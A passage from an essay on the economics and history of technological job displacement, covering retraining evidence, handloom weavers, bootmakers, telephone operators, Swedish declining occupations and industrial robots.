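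The yearly gain in earnings had disappeared by the tenth year, though. Hyman thinks the skills workers learned became obsolete, partly because many of the courses were short. Benefits and training for a worker who took everything available cost about $50,000, as much as the gain in earnings, although much of that cost was income the worker could live on. Hyman estimates the programme's rate of return at between 0 and 9.1 per cent, and considers this a lower bound.

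The largest gains come from Denmark, where education is free and income support is generous. *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2025) follows workers who had an accident at work. Like automation, an injury can destroy the value of someone's manual skill. Some vocational qualifications lead directly to a related degree and others do not. A carpenter can enter a degree in construction architecture, for example, while a landscape gardener would first have to complete high school. Injured workers in the two kinds of trade were otherwise similar, so the difference in access can show the effect of the degree.

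In *Reskilling and Resilience*, Humlum and Plato found that injured workers' earnings fell by a lasting 40 per cent on average. Those who retrained earned 25 per cent more than before the accident, and public subsidies for retraining repaid themselves four times over. Similar workers without access to a degree ended up on disability benefits. Retraining also prevented one case of depression for every three injured workers, and the effect on their partners was just as large. But only about 13 per cent of injured workers had enrolled in any course of study within ten years.

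The Danish result may not carry over fully to automation. An injured carpenter still enters a labour market where construction architects are in demand, whereas a technology that displaces thousands of carpenters at once could leave them competing for the same places.

### Workers exposed to artificial intelligence

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records of American federal training from 2012 to 2023. A worker counts as exposed if machine learning could do many of the tasks in their old occupation. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were common examples (Harvard Gazette, 2025). The study matches each trainee with a similar person from an equally exposed occupation who received only job-search help.

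Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter, or about 14 per cent, than the workers they were matched with in the nine months after the programme. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained about a third more. People who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040, or 29 per cent less than exposed trainees in general. In 25 to 40 per cent of occupations, workers on average moved to jobs both better paid and more exposed to AI. In a revised version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24, mainly because people moved into less exposed work.

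These estimates come from matching rather than random assignment. The 2025 version included only people who had earnings in every quarter studied, and states recorded occupations for only 22 per cent of training spells. Most of the period came before generative AI was widely used, so the results describe people who left occupations that AI could affect, not people displaced by AI. Gains were rising in 2021 and 2022, when employers were unusually short of workers, and could fall again in a slack labour market.

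Jacobs and Canedy (2026) report less encouraging results in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* In 23 million records from the same federal system, they found that only about 5 per cent of participants received any training. Among participants with usable records, 45 per cent returned to their old industry and 27 per cent to their old occupation. Wages rose for 76 per cent of those who trained, but only 39 per cent moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks and 29 per cent to work with fewer routine manual ones. Apprenticeships had the best results, though they had no random control group either.

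The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hyman and colleagues measured what training added for the few who got it, while Jacobs and Canedy mostly described people who got only lighter help. Jacobs and Canedy also left out people who had no job afterwards, so their results probably overstate how well people did. The most common occupation after training was driving heavy trucks, which 16 per cent of trainees did. It pays better than a cashier's job, but it could be lost to self-driving vehicles.

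Some workers are better able to change jobs without a retraining programme. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores occupations by characteristics that help people change jobs. Of the 34.7 million workers most exposed to AI, 23.9 million are in occupations that score above the median, while 3.3 million combine high exposure with little capacity to adapt. These scores are predictions, not records of actual job changes. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recommends fast help, lasting commitment, and a combination of compensation and retraining for people AI displaces.

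### Why the results differ so much

| Programme | Comparison | Effect on earnings | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal training | Random offer of funding | None detected | 30 months |
| US one-to-one job help | Random offer | +7% or +20% | 36 or 30 months |
| US sector programmes | Random offer after screening | +12% to +34% | 5 to 11 years |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Lenient and strict officials | About +$50,000 in total | 10 years |
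| Danish degrees after injury | Trades with and without access to a degree | 25% above pay before injury | Varies |
| US training, AI-exposed workers | Matched job seekers | About +14% | 9 months |

The estimates differ partly because the studies compare different things. The federal experiment measured the effect of offering funding to people who could often train without it. The Danish figure of 25 per cent is the gain over workers' own earlier pay. Their gain over what they would have earned without a degree is much larger, because many would have been on benefits.

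The programmes also differed greatly in length and content. The offer of federal funding added an average of 89 hours of training per person, including people who did none, while a Danish bachelor's degree takes three or four years. Per Scholas succeeded with courses of only 15 weeks. They led to recognised certificates in a field where employers were hiring, and the staff helped people get the jobs.

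Demand for workers also affects how well retraining programmes work, but the evidence conflicts. Hyman and colleagues found the largest gains when labour was scarce, but a review of more than 200 evaluations, which they cite, suggested that such programmes work better when unemployment is high. In a French experiment that Katz and colleagues describe, job-search help in weak labour markets benefited participants largely at the expense of other job seekers. A programme can then look successful because its participants took jobs that the control group would otherwise have had. Training that adds scarce skills is less likely to have this problem than help with applications.

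### Why older workers gain less

Older workers have fewer years to recover the cost of retraining. Suppose a course costs $30,000 in fees and lost wages and raises pay by $3,000 a year, so it takes ten years to break even. A 30-year-old would then have 25 more years of higher pay before retiring at 65, while a 55-year-old would only break even by retirement.

Having fewer working years left can't be the whole explanation. If gains fade within ten years, as they did under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a 45-year-old has time to collect as much as a 25-year-old. Older workers also tend to lose more when they change trades, because part of their old pay rewarded experience that a new employer doesn't need. Many have been out of work for longer or have more trouble getting hired. In the records that Jacobs and Canedy studied, about 79 per cent of 20-year-olds were unemployed when they entered the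 programme, compared with nearly 89 per cent of people close to retirement.

Much of the age gap, however, comes from older workers not retraining. About half of injured Danes aged 20 to 25 went on to higher education, and nobody over 50 did. Only 6 per cent of those aged 40 to 50 retrained, although Humlum and colleagues estimate that the subsidies would pay for themselves for 34 per cent. The next worker in that age group who could have retrained lost about $75,000 by not doing so. The researchers point to limited access to courses, the distance to colleges and the difficulty of paying for years without a wage, even though education in Denmark is free.

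For people over 50, topping up the wages of a lower-paid job may work better than retraining. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered them wage insurance, which did not require retraining and for up to two years paid half the difference between the old wage and a lower new one, up to a limit. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit. According to the NBER's summary, eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and over four years they earned $18,000 more, a gain of 26 per cent. By the fourth year they were no more likely to be employed than the others. The insurance worked mainly by shortening the time without a job.

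## What averages across generations hide

Older workers who lose a trade seldom retrain, but average pay can recover anyway, because some of them retire each year and younger people start work with other skills. The average includes only people who have a job at the time, so if a weaver on 75 pence a week dies and a mill hand starts on 124, average pay goes up although nobody has had a rise.

### Weavers and mill hands in one average

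George Wood's figures for the cotton industry, which are rough for the handloom weavers, show how much depends on whom an average includes.

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 90,000 at 121 pence a week | 126,000 at 124 pence |
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 at 240 pence | 240,000 at 99 pence |
| Whole industry | 274,000 at 201 pence | 366,000 at 108 pence |

In the factories alone, pay rose by 2 or 3 per cent in fourteen years. Across the whole industry it fell by 46 per cent, or by about half after allowing for prices, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. (The paper's text gives total employment in 1820 as 336,000, but its own figures for the two groups add up to 366,000.)

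Historians can easily end up with only the factory figures, because the factories survived. Wood counts just 3,000 handloom weavers left by 1862. Anyone who traced pay backwards from the trades that existed that year would leave out two-thirds of the people who worked in cotton in 1806. Wood's count also leaves out the hand spinners.

The industry's average later recovered, and it would have done so even if nobody's pay had changed. Suppose that factory workers earned 124 pence throughout and handloom weavers earned 75, their pay in 1830. Wood's employment figures then give these averages:

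| | Factory workers | Handloom weavers | Average weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831 | 187,000 | 240,000 | 96 pence |
| 1839 | 259,000 | 135,000 | 107 pence |
| 1850 | 331,000 | 40,000 | 119 pence |
| 1862 | 452,000 | 3,000 | 124 pence |

Average pay rises by 28 per cent, and all of the rise comes from weavers leaving the count and factory workers joining it.

Some of those weavers moved to other work rather than retiring or dying. If weavers' ages were spread evenly over a forty-year working life, one in forty would have retired each year. With no new recruits, the 240,000 weavers of 1831 would have shrunk to 144,000 by 1847, but Wood's figure for that year is 53,000. Around 90,000 more must have died early, emigrated or found other jobs. Mokyr and colleagues note that emigration to North America became more of an option after 1840. A weaver who got a mill job at 124 pence earned more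 than in 1830, but only about half of what weavers had earned in 1806.

### Wives' earnings and other counties

Most wage series for the period follow men, so they miss any loss of women's earnings. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* uses Gregory Clark's farm wages, which put a labourer's pay at about 11.4 pence a day in the 1770s. If his wife spun for as many days at 4 pence, the figure Schneider uses, the couple earned 15.4 pence a day. Suppose her work then disappeared while his real pay rose by 12 per cent, as the average real wage did between 1770 and 1820 in Crafts's figures. The couple's income would have fallen by 17 per cent, to 12.8 pence at 1770s prices, while a men's wage series would have shown a 12 per cent rise. If she had earned the 12 pence a day that Allen once claimed for spinners, the couple's income would have fallen by 45 per cent.

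In the example, the wife finds no other paid work, which is probably too pessimistic for Lancashire and about right for many southern villages. The example also leaves out anything else she did with the time, such as growing food or looking after children. But it is too optimistic about the husband's pay in much of the south, where real wages fell while they rose in the industrial north. A national average attributes some of Lancashire's gains to a couple in Wiltshire.

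### Pay over a whole career

Most comparisons of living standards are between two dates, such as 1780 and 1840, but few people worked in both years. This matters because, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. Mokyr and colleagues, who are generally optimistic about technology, concede this point.

The table below shows real pay for imaginary workers who start at 15, stop at 55 and earn the average wage every year. It uses Crafts's figures up to 1840 and the growth that Allen reports from then until 1900, with pay in 1770 set to 100. The career average gives mid-career pay twice the weight of pay at the start or the end.

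| Born | Working years | Pay at start | Pay at end | Change | Career average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1765 | 1780–1820 | 105 | 112 | +7% | 109 |
| 1785 | 1800–1840 | 109 | 127 | +17% | 115 |
| 1805 | 1820–1860 | 112 | 150 | +34% | 129 |
| 1825 | 1840–1880 | 127 | 206 | +62% | 158 |
| 1845 | 1860–1900 | 150 | 283 | +89% | 211 |

Someone born in 1785 earned about 6 per cent more over a career than someone born twenty years earlier. By the same comparison, someone born in 1845 earned about a third more. Even a worker born in 1805 got most of the improvement after the age of 35.

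The choice of price index makes a big difference to the estimated wage gains of someone who started work in 1815, but hardly any to those of someone who was about to stop working then. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* reports that Feinstein, Allen and Clark all find that real wages stagnated before 1815, but they find rises of 21, 25 and 51 per cent between 1815 and 1851.

Mokyr and colleagues cite Feinstein's finding that wages rose by less than 30 per cent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. In Crafts's figures, pay fell clearly behind output only around 1840, so pay was slow to rise mainly because output itself grew slowly. Either way, the worker born in 1765 saw hardly any improvement in pay over a career.

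Real careers varied much more than these imaginary ones. Wood collected estimates for a handloom-weaving family of six near Colne in Lancashire. In 1814 the family could earn 52 shillings a week, which left 46s 9d after loom repairs and rent. By 1833 it could earn 12 shillings, which left 7s 9d. A weaver who was 30 in 1814 was only 49 by then. Starting in 1814 exaggerates the decline, because earnings dropped by a third in 1815, and prices also fell over the period. But neither comes close to explaining an 83 per cent fall in what the family had left. Over the same years, the country's average real wage rose a little.

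### Why some new jobs go to older workers and others to the young

An economy can staff new kinds of work either with people who already have jobs or with people just starting out. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) compared the growth of American manufacturing after 1900 with the spread of computers and communications technology in the United States after 1980. Using census records of men aged 16 to 64, they measured how many workers in each occupation were in manufacturing industries in 1900, or in industries that spent heavily on computing and communications around 1980, and then tracked employment over the next forty years.

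One standard deviation of extra exposure to the new technology was associated with roughly 20 per cent more growth in an occupation after 1900 and 10 per cent more after 1980. (The paper prints these as 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, but they are changes in logarithms.) After 1900 the manufacturing jobs filled quickly, and men over 30 moved into them almost as readily as younger men, whose response was only 21 per cent larger. After 1980 older men hardly moved into the computer-heavy occupations, and the response of younger men was 124 per cent larger. In 17 developed countries, recent growth in such occupations was also stronger among younger workers.

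Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to skills. They scored occupations by how much manual, routine and cognitive work each involved, and measured how different the growing occupations were from the rest. Factory jobs in 1900 were fairly similar to the work people already did. In Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Will Benefit from AI?*, Adão gives the example of a farm labourer who could learn factory labouring within weeks or months. Computer-heavy occupations, which included scientists and managers, differed much more from the work most people did.

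Pay data support this explanation. Relative pay in the exposed occupations rose quickly in the 1980s, but employment in them grew only after 2000. Employers apparently wanted skills that few people had, and had to wait for young people to acquire them. If firms had simply been slow to buy computers, pay and employment would have risen slowly together.

Change is slow when it depends on new entrants. If one worker in forty retires each year and every recruit chooses the new kind of work, only a quarter of the workforce does it after ten years. In the meantime, the higher pay goes first to the few who already have the skills, then to the young. Average pay across all men in those decades combines these gains with the pay of older men who stayed in the old kind of work.

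Adão and colleagues considered other explanations. One is that older men generally found it easier to change jobs in 1900, but moving from a farm to a city was costly and there was little insurance against a bad move. Another is that computers suit the young, but in German survey data, older and younger people in similarly exposed occupations reported using computers and the internet about equally.

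The evidence for 1900 is thinner than for 1980. Nobody recorded the tasks of each occupation then, so Adão and colleagues assumed the occupations ranked in much the same order as in 1980. The census did not ask about pay until 1940. Manufacturing employment also grew for reasons besides technology, including the First World War. The study covers only men, so it offers no evidence on trades like telephone operating, whose workers were mostly young women.

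### Who got the new jobs in bootmaking

Total employment in English bootmaking fell only slightly, from about 220,000 people in 1851 to about 213,000 in 1911, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. During that time, employers adapted the sewing machine to leather, and a worker using the new methods could produce more than four times as much as one using the old. Riveters, machinists and clerks replaced the craftsmen who had made whole boots by hand.

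Counts by industry don't show when new jobs replace old ones within the same industry. Vipond (2022), in *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*, explains that historians have usually worked with about 800 occupational categories, while the descriptions people gave in the census contain about 15,000. For her doctoral thesis, *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond, 2024), she trained software to sort the original descriptions in 180 million census entries by task. She found that 152,000 handcraft jobs in bootmaking disappeared while 144,000 new jobs appeared. The old jobs declined in every English county, but the new ones were mainly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire.

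Vipond then linked individuals' records from one census to the next to see who had lost out. Few existing bootmakers had, and especially few of the men. The handcraft trade shrank because young men stopped entering it.

Bootmaking lost 152,000 jobs over sixty years, or about 2,500 a year. A trade of 220,000 people with forty-year careers loses about 5,500 a year to retirement, so bootmakers could have kept their jobs for decades if the trade took on 3,000 recruits a year instead of 5,500. But handloom weaving lost nearly 12,000 workers a year between 1831 and 1847, about twice as fast as weavers would have retired, so many had to leave in mid-career.

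What the young men lost is less clear. A bootmaker's son in Devon could no longer count on his father's trade, and the factory jobs were far away. But real wages rose strongly for most of those sixty years, so some young men may have avoided bootmaking because they had better offers. The results are also more reliable for men than for women, who are harder to trace between censuses because they usually changed their surname when they married.

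In the United States, mechanisation of the same trade did much more damage. In *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, Cockriel (2024) studied the McKay stitcher, a machine introduced in 1861 that let a less skilled worker sew soles to shoes sixty times faster than a craftsman. The patent's owner licensed it in only a few places, and in 1870 some 700 machines were in use in 15 counties. Shoemakers elsewhere faced competition if railways could bring in the cheap shoes. Cockriel measured the gap between shoemakers and other craftsmen in the same counties, then compared that gap across counties with more and less exposure to the machine.

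Within ten years, almost 70 per cent of shoemakers in the most exposed counties had left the trade, compared with 54 per cent in the least exposed. Many went into low-skilled jobs, and few moved far. Among shoemakers who reported property worth more than $100, those in highly exposed counties had 16 per cent less, a difference worth 1.3 years' wages.

Shoemakers' children lost too. Before the machine, 29 per cent of them were shoemakers ten years later, and in the following decade only 15 per cent were. In the exposed counties they were less likely to stay in education and more likely to enter badly paid work, and they were still in lower-paid occupations in 1900. Cockriel estimates that, in the most exposed tenth of the trade, shoemakers lost up to 2.2 years' wages and their children up to 2.5. The new factory jobs went largely to people from other families. The fathers of people entering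 the industry had been richer and more literate than average before the machine but were poorer and less literate than average afterwards, so the machine opened the trade to people who could not have entered it before.

The estimates of how many years' wages shoemakers lost depend on a model that uses the number of people who left the trade to infer how much its value fell, because few wage records survive. Shoemakers in the exposed counties were already leaving faster in the 1850s, mostly in Massachusetts, where workshops had begun to divide up the work. But Cockriel's main results hold after allowing for the falling cost of transport from Boston, which makes the machine the more likely cause.

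Vipond concludes that the speed of adoption determines which workers are harmed. If adoption is slow enough, existing workers are protected and new entrants have to look elsewhere. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, reaches a similar conclusion using a model of AI adoption with limited retraining places. Faster adoption displaces the same number of people in less time, so more of them fail to get a place and some leave the workforce permanently. Two economies can reach the same level of automation with very different effects on workers along the way.

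This is compatible with Adão and colleagues' finding that slow transitions do the most harm to people already at work, because they are describing how slowly workers move into the new jobs rather than, as Vipond is, how slowly employers bring in the machines. People already at work do best when the machines arrive gradually and the new work resembles the old.

### Whether society should judge by the average anyway

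A defender of averages can accept all of this and still argue that a government deciding whether to allow a machine has to consider everyone, including people who have not yet started work. If the hand spinners of 1780 had been able to block the spinning mill, their great-grandchildren would have been much poorer. Real pay in 1900 was more than two and a half times its level in 1780, and the population was far larger, so any reasonable sum of the gains and losses across all these lives strongly favours the machines.

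Even a technology's total benefit across generations depends on when the gains arrive. In Adão and colleagues' model, that total is smaller when workers can't transfer their skills to the technology, because consumption takes longer to rise. An increase in older workers' ability to switch that is large by the model's standards removes a third of the loss from the slow transition. Policies that help existing workers switch can therefore raise the average too.

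Parents may also count their children's gains as their own. Suppose a father loses £10 a year, and thirty years later his son earns £15 a year more because of the same machines. If the father cares about his son's money as much as his own, but discounts it by 2 per cent for each year he has to wait, the son's gain is worth about £8 a year to him, which is less than he lost. Two sons' gains would be worth about £17, which is more than he lost. Families in this period were large, which strengthens the case that children's gains made up for their parents' losses.

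The argument that children's gains make up for their parents' losses fails if the gains went to other families' children. In Cockriel's study, the shoemakers' own children lost as much as their fathers did, while the children of poorer families got the factory jobs. The daughters and granddaughters of hand spinners were still short of work in the 1830s. Some displaced workers had no children, and others had children who died of diseases in the towns. The argument works better for families that lived near the new industries, as many Lancashire weavers did, and had children young enough to enter them.

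Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. The winners probably could have compensated the handloom weavers. Raising the pay of all 240,000 of them in 1831 from 75 pence a week to the factory level of 124 would have cost about £2.5 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of the national income of 1801. Adão suggests something similar for present-day workers, with payments that shrink as younger people replace those who lost out. To avoid propping up the trade, Parliament would have had to restrict the money to people who were already weavers and let them keep it if they left.

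## Later technologies: telephone exchanges, electric power, robots and office computers

Hardly any records show what happened to individual handloom weavers after they left the trade, but twentieth-century records are much better. Researchers can trace American telephone operators from one census to the next, and Swedish and German workers from year to year through government files. This lets them compare workers whose jobs were automated with similar workers whose jobs were not.

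### Telephone operators

In the early telephone network, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920 operators made up about 2 per cent of the American female workforce, and AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. Most operators were young, white, American-born women. The work was fast and tiring, and as many as 40 per cent of operators left each year, but it paid better than factory work.

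The manual system became more expensive as it grew, because every new subscriber could call all the existing ones and more calls had to pass through several operators. In 1919 AT&T began replacing switchboards with machines that connected a call when the customer turned a dial. Each changeover took two or three years to prepare and a few minutes to carry out. The company had dials on 60 per cent of its telephones by 1940.

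Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually changed over to automatic exchanges all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had done so and about 2,600 had not. Larger cities generally changed over first, but managers of AT&T's regional companies chose the dates, so similar cities could change over years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. After a changeover, the number of young women working as operators fell almost immediately by 50 to 80 per cent.

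Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that people had compiled on the genealogy website FamilySearch to follow the women who already had these jobs, even if they had married and changed their surnames. They traced about 27,000 operators to the next census, ten years later, and compared each with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood. Then they checked whether operators did worse, relative to these neighbours, in cities that had changed over than in cities that had not.

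| Effect of the changeover, up to ten years later | Operators aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 | Over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of still being an operator | −5 points | −7 points | −14 points |
| Chance of having paid work | −4 points | −3 points | −7 points |
| Typical pay in their occupation, if working | −6% | −6% | −4% |

Women over 25 are the only group whose paid work fell in every version of the comparison. They were also the most likely to have stayed in the job if it had not been automated. In cities that kept their switchboards, about 40 per cent of operators over 25 were still doing the job ten years later, against 17 per cent of those aged 16 to 20. Most of the younger women would have left anyway, often to marry.

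The last row of the table probably understates the loss, because it uses the typical pay for each occupation in 1940 and leaves out the pay that experienced operators lost by starting again at the bottom of another trade. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities is smaller but more direct. A year later, 18 worked for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. Many of them had spent time unemployed and now earned less.

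Young women who reached working age after the changeover did much better. The lost operator jobs would have employed about 0.7 per cent of all the young women in these cities, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the share who were working. That estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so it is still possible that none of the lost jobs were replaced. The evidence that young women moved into other occupations is firmer. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points, in typing and secretarial work by 0.5, and in beauty parlours and office-machine work by about 0.2 together. Secretarial jobs paid about as well as operator jobs, but restaurant jobs paid less, and teenagers were the most likely to take them. The typical pay of the occupations that 16- to 20-year-olds entered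 fell by about 2 per cent.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, dial telephones came close to being a so-so technology. They saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. Local telephone companies usually raised their charges after a changeover, so cheaper calls can't explain why employment held up. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for the women who would have become operators. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, and job titles such as "medical stenographer" date from this period. The growth was weaker in cities that kept their switchboards, which suggests that those industries would not have hired as many secretaries without the changeover.

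High turnover also limited the number of dismissals. If 40 per cent of operators left each year and every operator was equally likely to leave, a company that stopped hiring permanent staff would have lost 64 of every 100 operators within two years and 78 within three, about as long as a changeover took to prepare. In practice, older women were the most likely to stay, so the dismissals presumably fell mostly on them.

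### Steam and electric power in American factories

Unlike dial switching, which replaced one task in one industry, powered machinery changed work in hundreds of trades. Carroll Wright, the first US Commissioner of Labor, raised the problem of the "temporary displacement of labor" in his first report to Congress in 1886 (Atack, Margo and Rhode 2019, *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*). In 1894 Congress ordered a study of machinery's effects. Wright's department listed every operation needed to make each of more than 620 specific products by hand and by machine, and published the results in 1899.

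In a later paper, Atack and colleagues found from these lists that steam and water power accounted for only a third of the average time saved on each operation. The rest must have come from other differences between a workshop and a factory, and dividing the work into smaller steps is an obvious candidate.

Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023), in *De-skilling*, tested the old view that factories replaced craft workers with semi-skilled operatives, unskilled labourers and a few mechanics to maintain the machines. They concluded that steam and water power reduced the skill that jobs required. But the 1899 study they used recorded operations, not people's careers. It doesn't distinguish a craftsman who became a foreman from one who ended up sweeping the floor, so it can't show who lost or for how long.

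In the early twentieth century, factories that gave each machine its own electric motor no longer needed the overhead shafts and belts that had injured so many mill workers. But owners had to rebuild or rearrange their plants to get the benefit. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that American manufacturing productivity began to grow quickly only in the 1920s, some forty years after the first central power stations.

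Rowena Gray, in "Taking Technology to Task" (2013), compared American states that electrified their factories at different speeds and matched the changes to the tasks each occupation involved. Electrification increased demand for clerical, numerical and managerial skills relative to manual ones, and reduced demand for middle-skill jobs that relied on dexterity. Young people could prepare for the growing jobs because high schools were expanding fast. American women born in 1890 averaged a little over eight years of schooling, and those born in 1925 averaged nearly eleven. A 45-year-old whose job relied on dexterity could not easily go back to school, but Gray's data cover occupations, so they don't show what such workers did next.

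### Swedish careers in declining occupations

Typists, draughtsmen and seamstresses were among the workers whose occupations shrank after the mid-1980s, as computers and other machines took over their tasks. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) measured what this cost individual workers in Sweden, where government records cover almost everyone. They added up each person's earnings from 1986 to 2013 for people who were 25 to 36 and employed in 1985.

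They counted an occupation as declining if employment in it fell by more than 25 per cent in the United States between 1984 and 2016. American figures have the advantage that Swedish workers' decisions to leave an occupation can't affect them. By this definition, 13 per cent of Swedish employees worked in declining occupations in 1985, and 8 per cent were in occupations that technology had probably helped to shrink. The economists compared these workers with others of the same sex, age, education, earnings and region. After these adjustments, men in the two groups had almost the same ability scores in tests for military service.

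| Loss over 28 years, compared with similar workers | Earnings | Equivalent in years of average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Average, allowing for personal characteristics | about 5% | 1.4 |
| Average, also allowing for type of occupation and industry | about 2% | 0.6 |
| Worst-paid third of each occupation | 8–11% | 2.2–3.1 |

The average worker also spent two to six months less in employment over the whole period, and someone in the worst-paid third spent 14 to 17 months less. These losses are relative to other workers, most of whom probably gained from technology, so the average loss compared with a Sweden without the new technology was probably smaller. Real median wages in Sweden grew by about 1.8 per cent a year, or roughly 65 per cent over 28 years, so a worker who ended up 5 per cent behind was still much better off than in 1985. A British weaver displaced after 1806 did not benefit from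 comparable wage growth.

Displaced workers could also have pushed down pay in the comparison group by moving into its occupations, which would hide part of the loss. Edin and colleagues tested this by leaving out groups of closely related occupations in which some declined and others did not. The estimated loss rose only slightly, to between 3 and 6 per cent.

The losses were modest mainly because people often changed occupations anyway. By 2013 more than 70 per cent of the whole sample had left their 1985 occupation or stopped working. The share still in their 1985 occupation was about 11 percentage points lower in the declining occupations than among similar workers elsewhere. An occupation can therefore shrink a lot without many dismissals. Those who stayed in a declining occupation did not do significantly worse than those who left, possibly because so many people left that the remaining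 workers were scarce enough to keep their pay up.

Edin and colleagues were surprised more by who lost most than by the size of the average loss. In Sweden, the lowest earners in each occupation lost most, whereas a simple theory predicts that the highest earners would. Suppose demand for typists falls and they can become cashiers without difficulty. The worst typists lose little, because they earned hardly more from typing than they could as cashiers. The best typists lose most, because few of them will also be exceptional cashiers. The Swedish result makes sense if changing jobs is difficult, but easier for people whom employers want. A weak typist who loses her job may spend months looking for another, while a good one is soon hired.

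Unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost working time, and retraining for just under a tenth. Among workers aged 37 to 48 in 1985, about half of the lost time came from retiring slightly early. Women lost more working time than men, but men lost more earnings.

### Robots in the United States and Germany

Industrial robots have spread unevenly, which lets economists compare places. Nobody has counted the robots in each district, so they estimate its exposure from the industries it had before the robots arrived:

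predicted exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × new robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationally)

German carmakers added more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers between 1994 and 2014. A county where carmaking provided 10 per cent of jobs would therefore be exposed to more than 10 robots per 1,000 workers from carmaking alone. This calculation assumes that local factories bought robots at the same rate as the rest of their industry.

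Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs*, applied this method to American commuting zones, areas where most residents also work. Before 1990, the places that were later highly exposed to robots followed the same trends as other places, so the later difference probably came from the robots. According to MIT Sloan, the published version estimates that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. If six people in ten have jobs, 1,000 workers come from a population of about 1,670, so each robot eliminates a little over three jobs. The estimated total loss was about 400,000 jobs.

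Germany had more robots per worker than the United States from 1994 to 2014, but total employment did not fall in the German counties more exposed to robots. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used social security records for 402 counties over those years. They estimate that each robot removed 1.7 factory jobs and added two jobs outside manufacturing, mostly in firms that serve other businesses, such as IT, cleaning and security companies. Neither estimate is statistically different from zero under the more cautious of the two margins of error they report, but the finding of no large overall loss is more secure.

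The records cover individual people as well as places, so they show who would otherwise have held the missing factory jobs. The table applies the estimates to a county with average exposure, which gained 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers.

| People holding factory jobs in 2014 | Effect of robots, per 1,000 factory jobs in 1994 |
|---|---|
| Factory workers of 1994, still at the same plant | +8 |
| Factory workers of 1994, now at another plant | −12 |
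| People who started work after 1994 | −11 |
| People who in 1994 had another kind of job, lived elsewhere or had no job | −7 |
| Total | −22 |

German manufacturing employment fell by about 17 per cent over the period, but robots account for only a small part of the decline. Surprisingly, workers exposed to robots were more likely to stay with their employer. Many moved to different work within the plant, usually in occupations with higher pay and less routine. Employers created fewer factory jobs for newcomers, who started in services instead. Young people in exposed counties also became more likely to go to university, so Dauth and colleagues think these young people may have gained in the long run. Vipond found much the same in English bootmaking.

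The average earnings of exposed German workers hardly changed, but workers who stayed at their plant earned more, while those who had to move to another plant or leave manufacturing earned significantly less and did not easily recover. Managers and technical scientists gained, and machine operators lost. Workers with and without degrees fared about equally, which means that much of the new inequality arose between workers who had seemed similar at the start.

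The American estimates compare places, so they can't show whether the missing jobs had belonged to older workers or would have gone to newcomers. The two countries also differ in more than their labour laws. The gain in German service jobs came mainly from robots in the car industry, which exports heavily, and a firm that can sell many more cars abroad has more reason to find other work for its staff.

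### Safer jobs and worse health

Robots mostly take over heavy and dangerous tasks such as welding and moving materials. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) found in *Industrial robots, Workers' safety, and health* that American workplaces had about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers a year where robot exposure was one standard deviation higher. But areas with more robots had more mental health problems and more deaths from drugs and alcohol.

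In Germany the researchers could follow the same people as their exposure to robots changed. A similar increase in exposure reduced the physical intensity of their work by 4 per cent and disability by 5 per cent, and had no significant effect on their mental health or satisfaction with work and life. Gihleb says in sciencenews.dk's *Automation is harmful to the mental health of its human co-workers* that the results differ because robots did not cause disruptive job losses in Germany.

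The explanation is plausible but has not been tested directly. The American health figures cover everyone in an area, including people who lost factory jobs or never got one, so they don't show that working beside a robot is more stressful. The reported rise in deaths, 37.8 per 100,000 people, is also hard to accept at face value, since drugs and alcohol killed roughly 30 per 100,000 Americans in 2016. Exposed areas may have had other problems that the researchers could not fully separate from the effects of robots. The fall in injuries is easier to believe, because robots do tasks that used to injure people.

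### Mobile email

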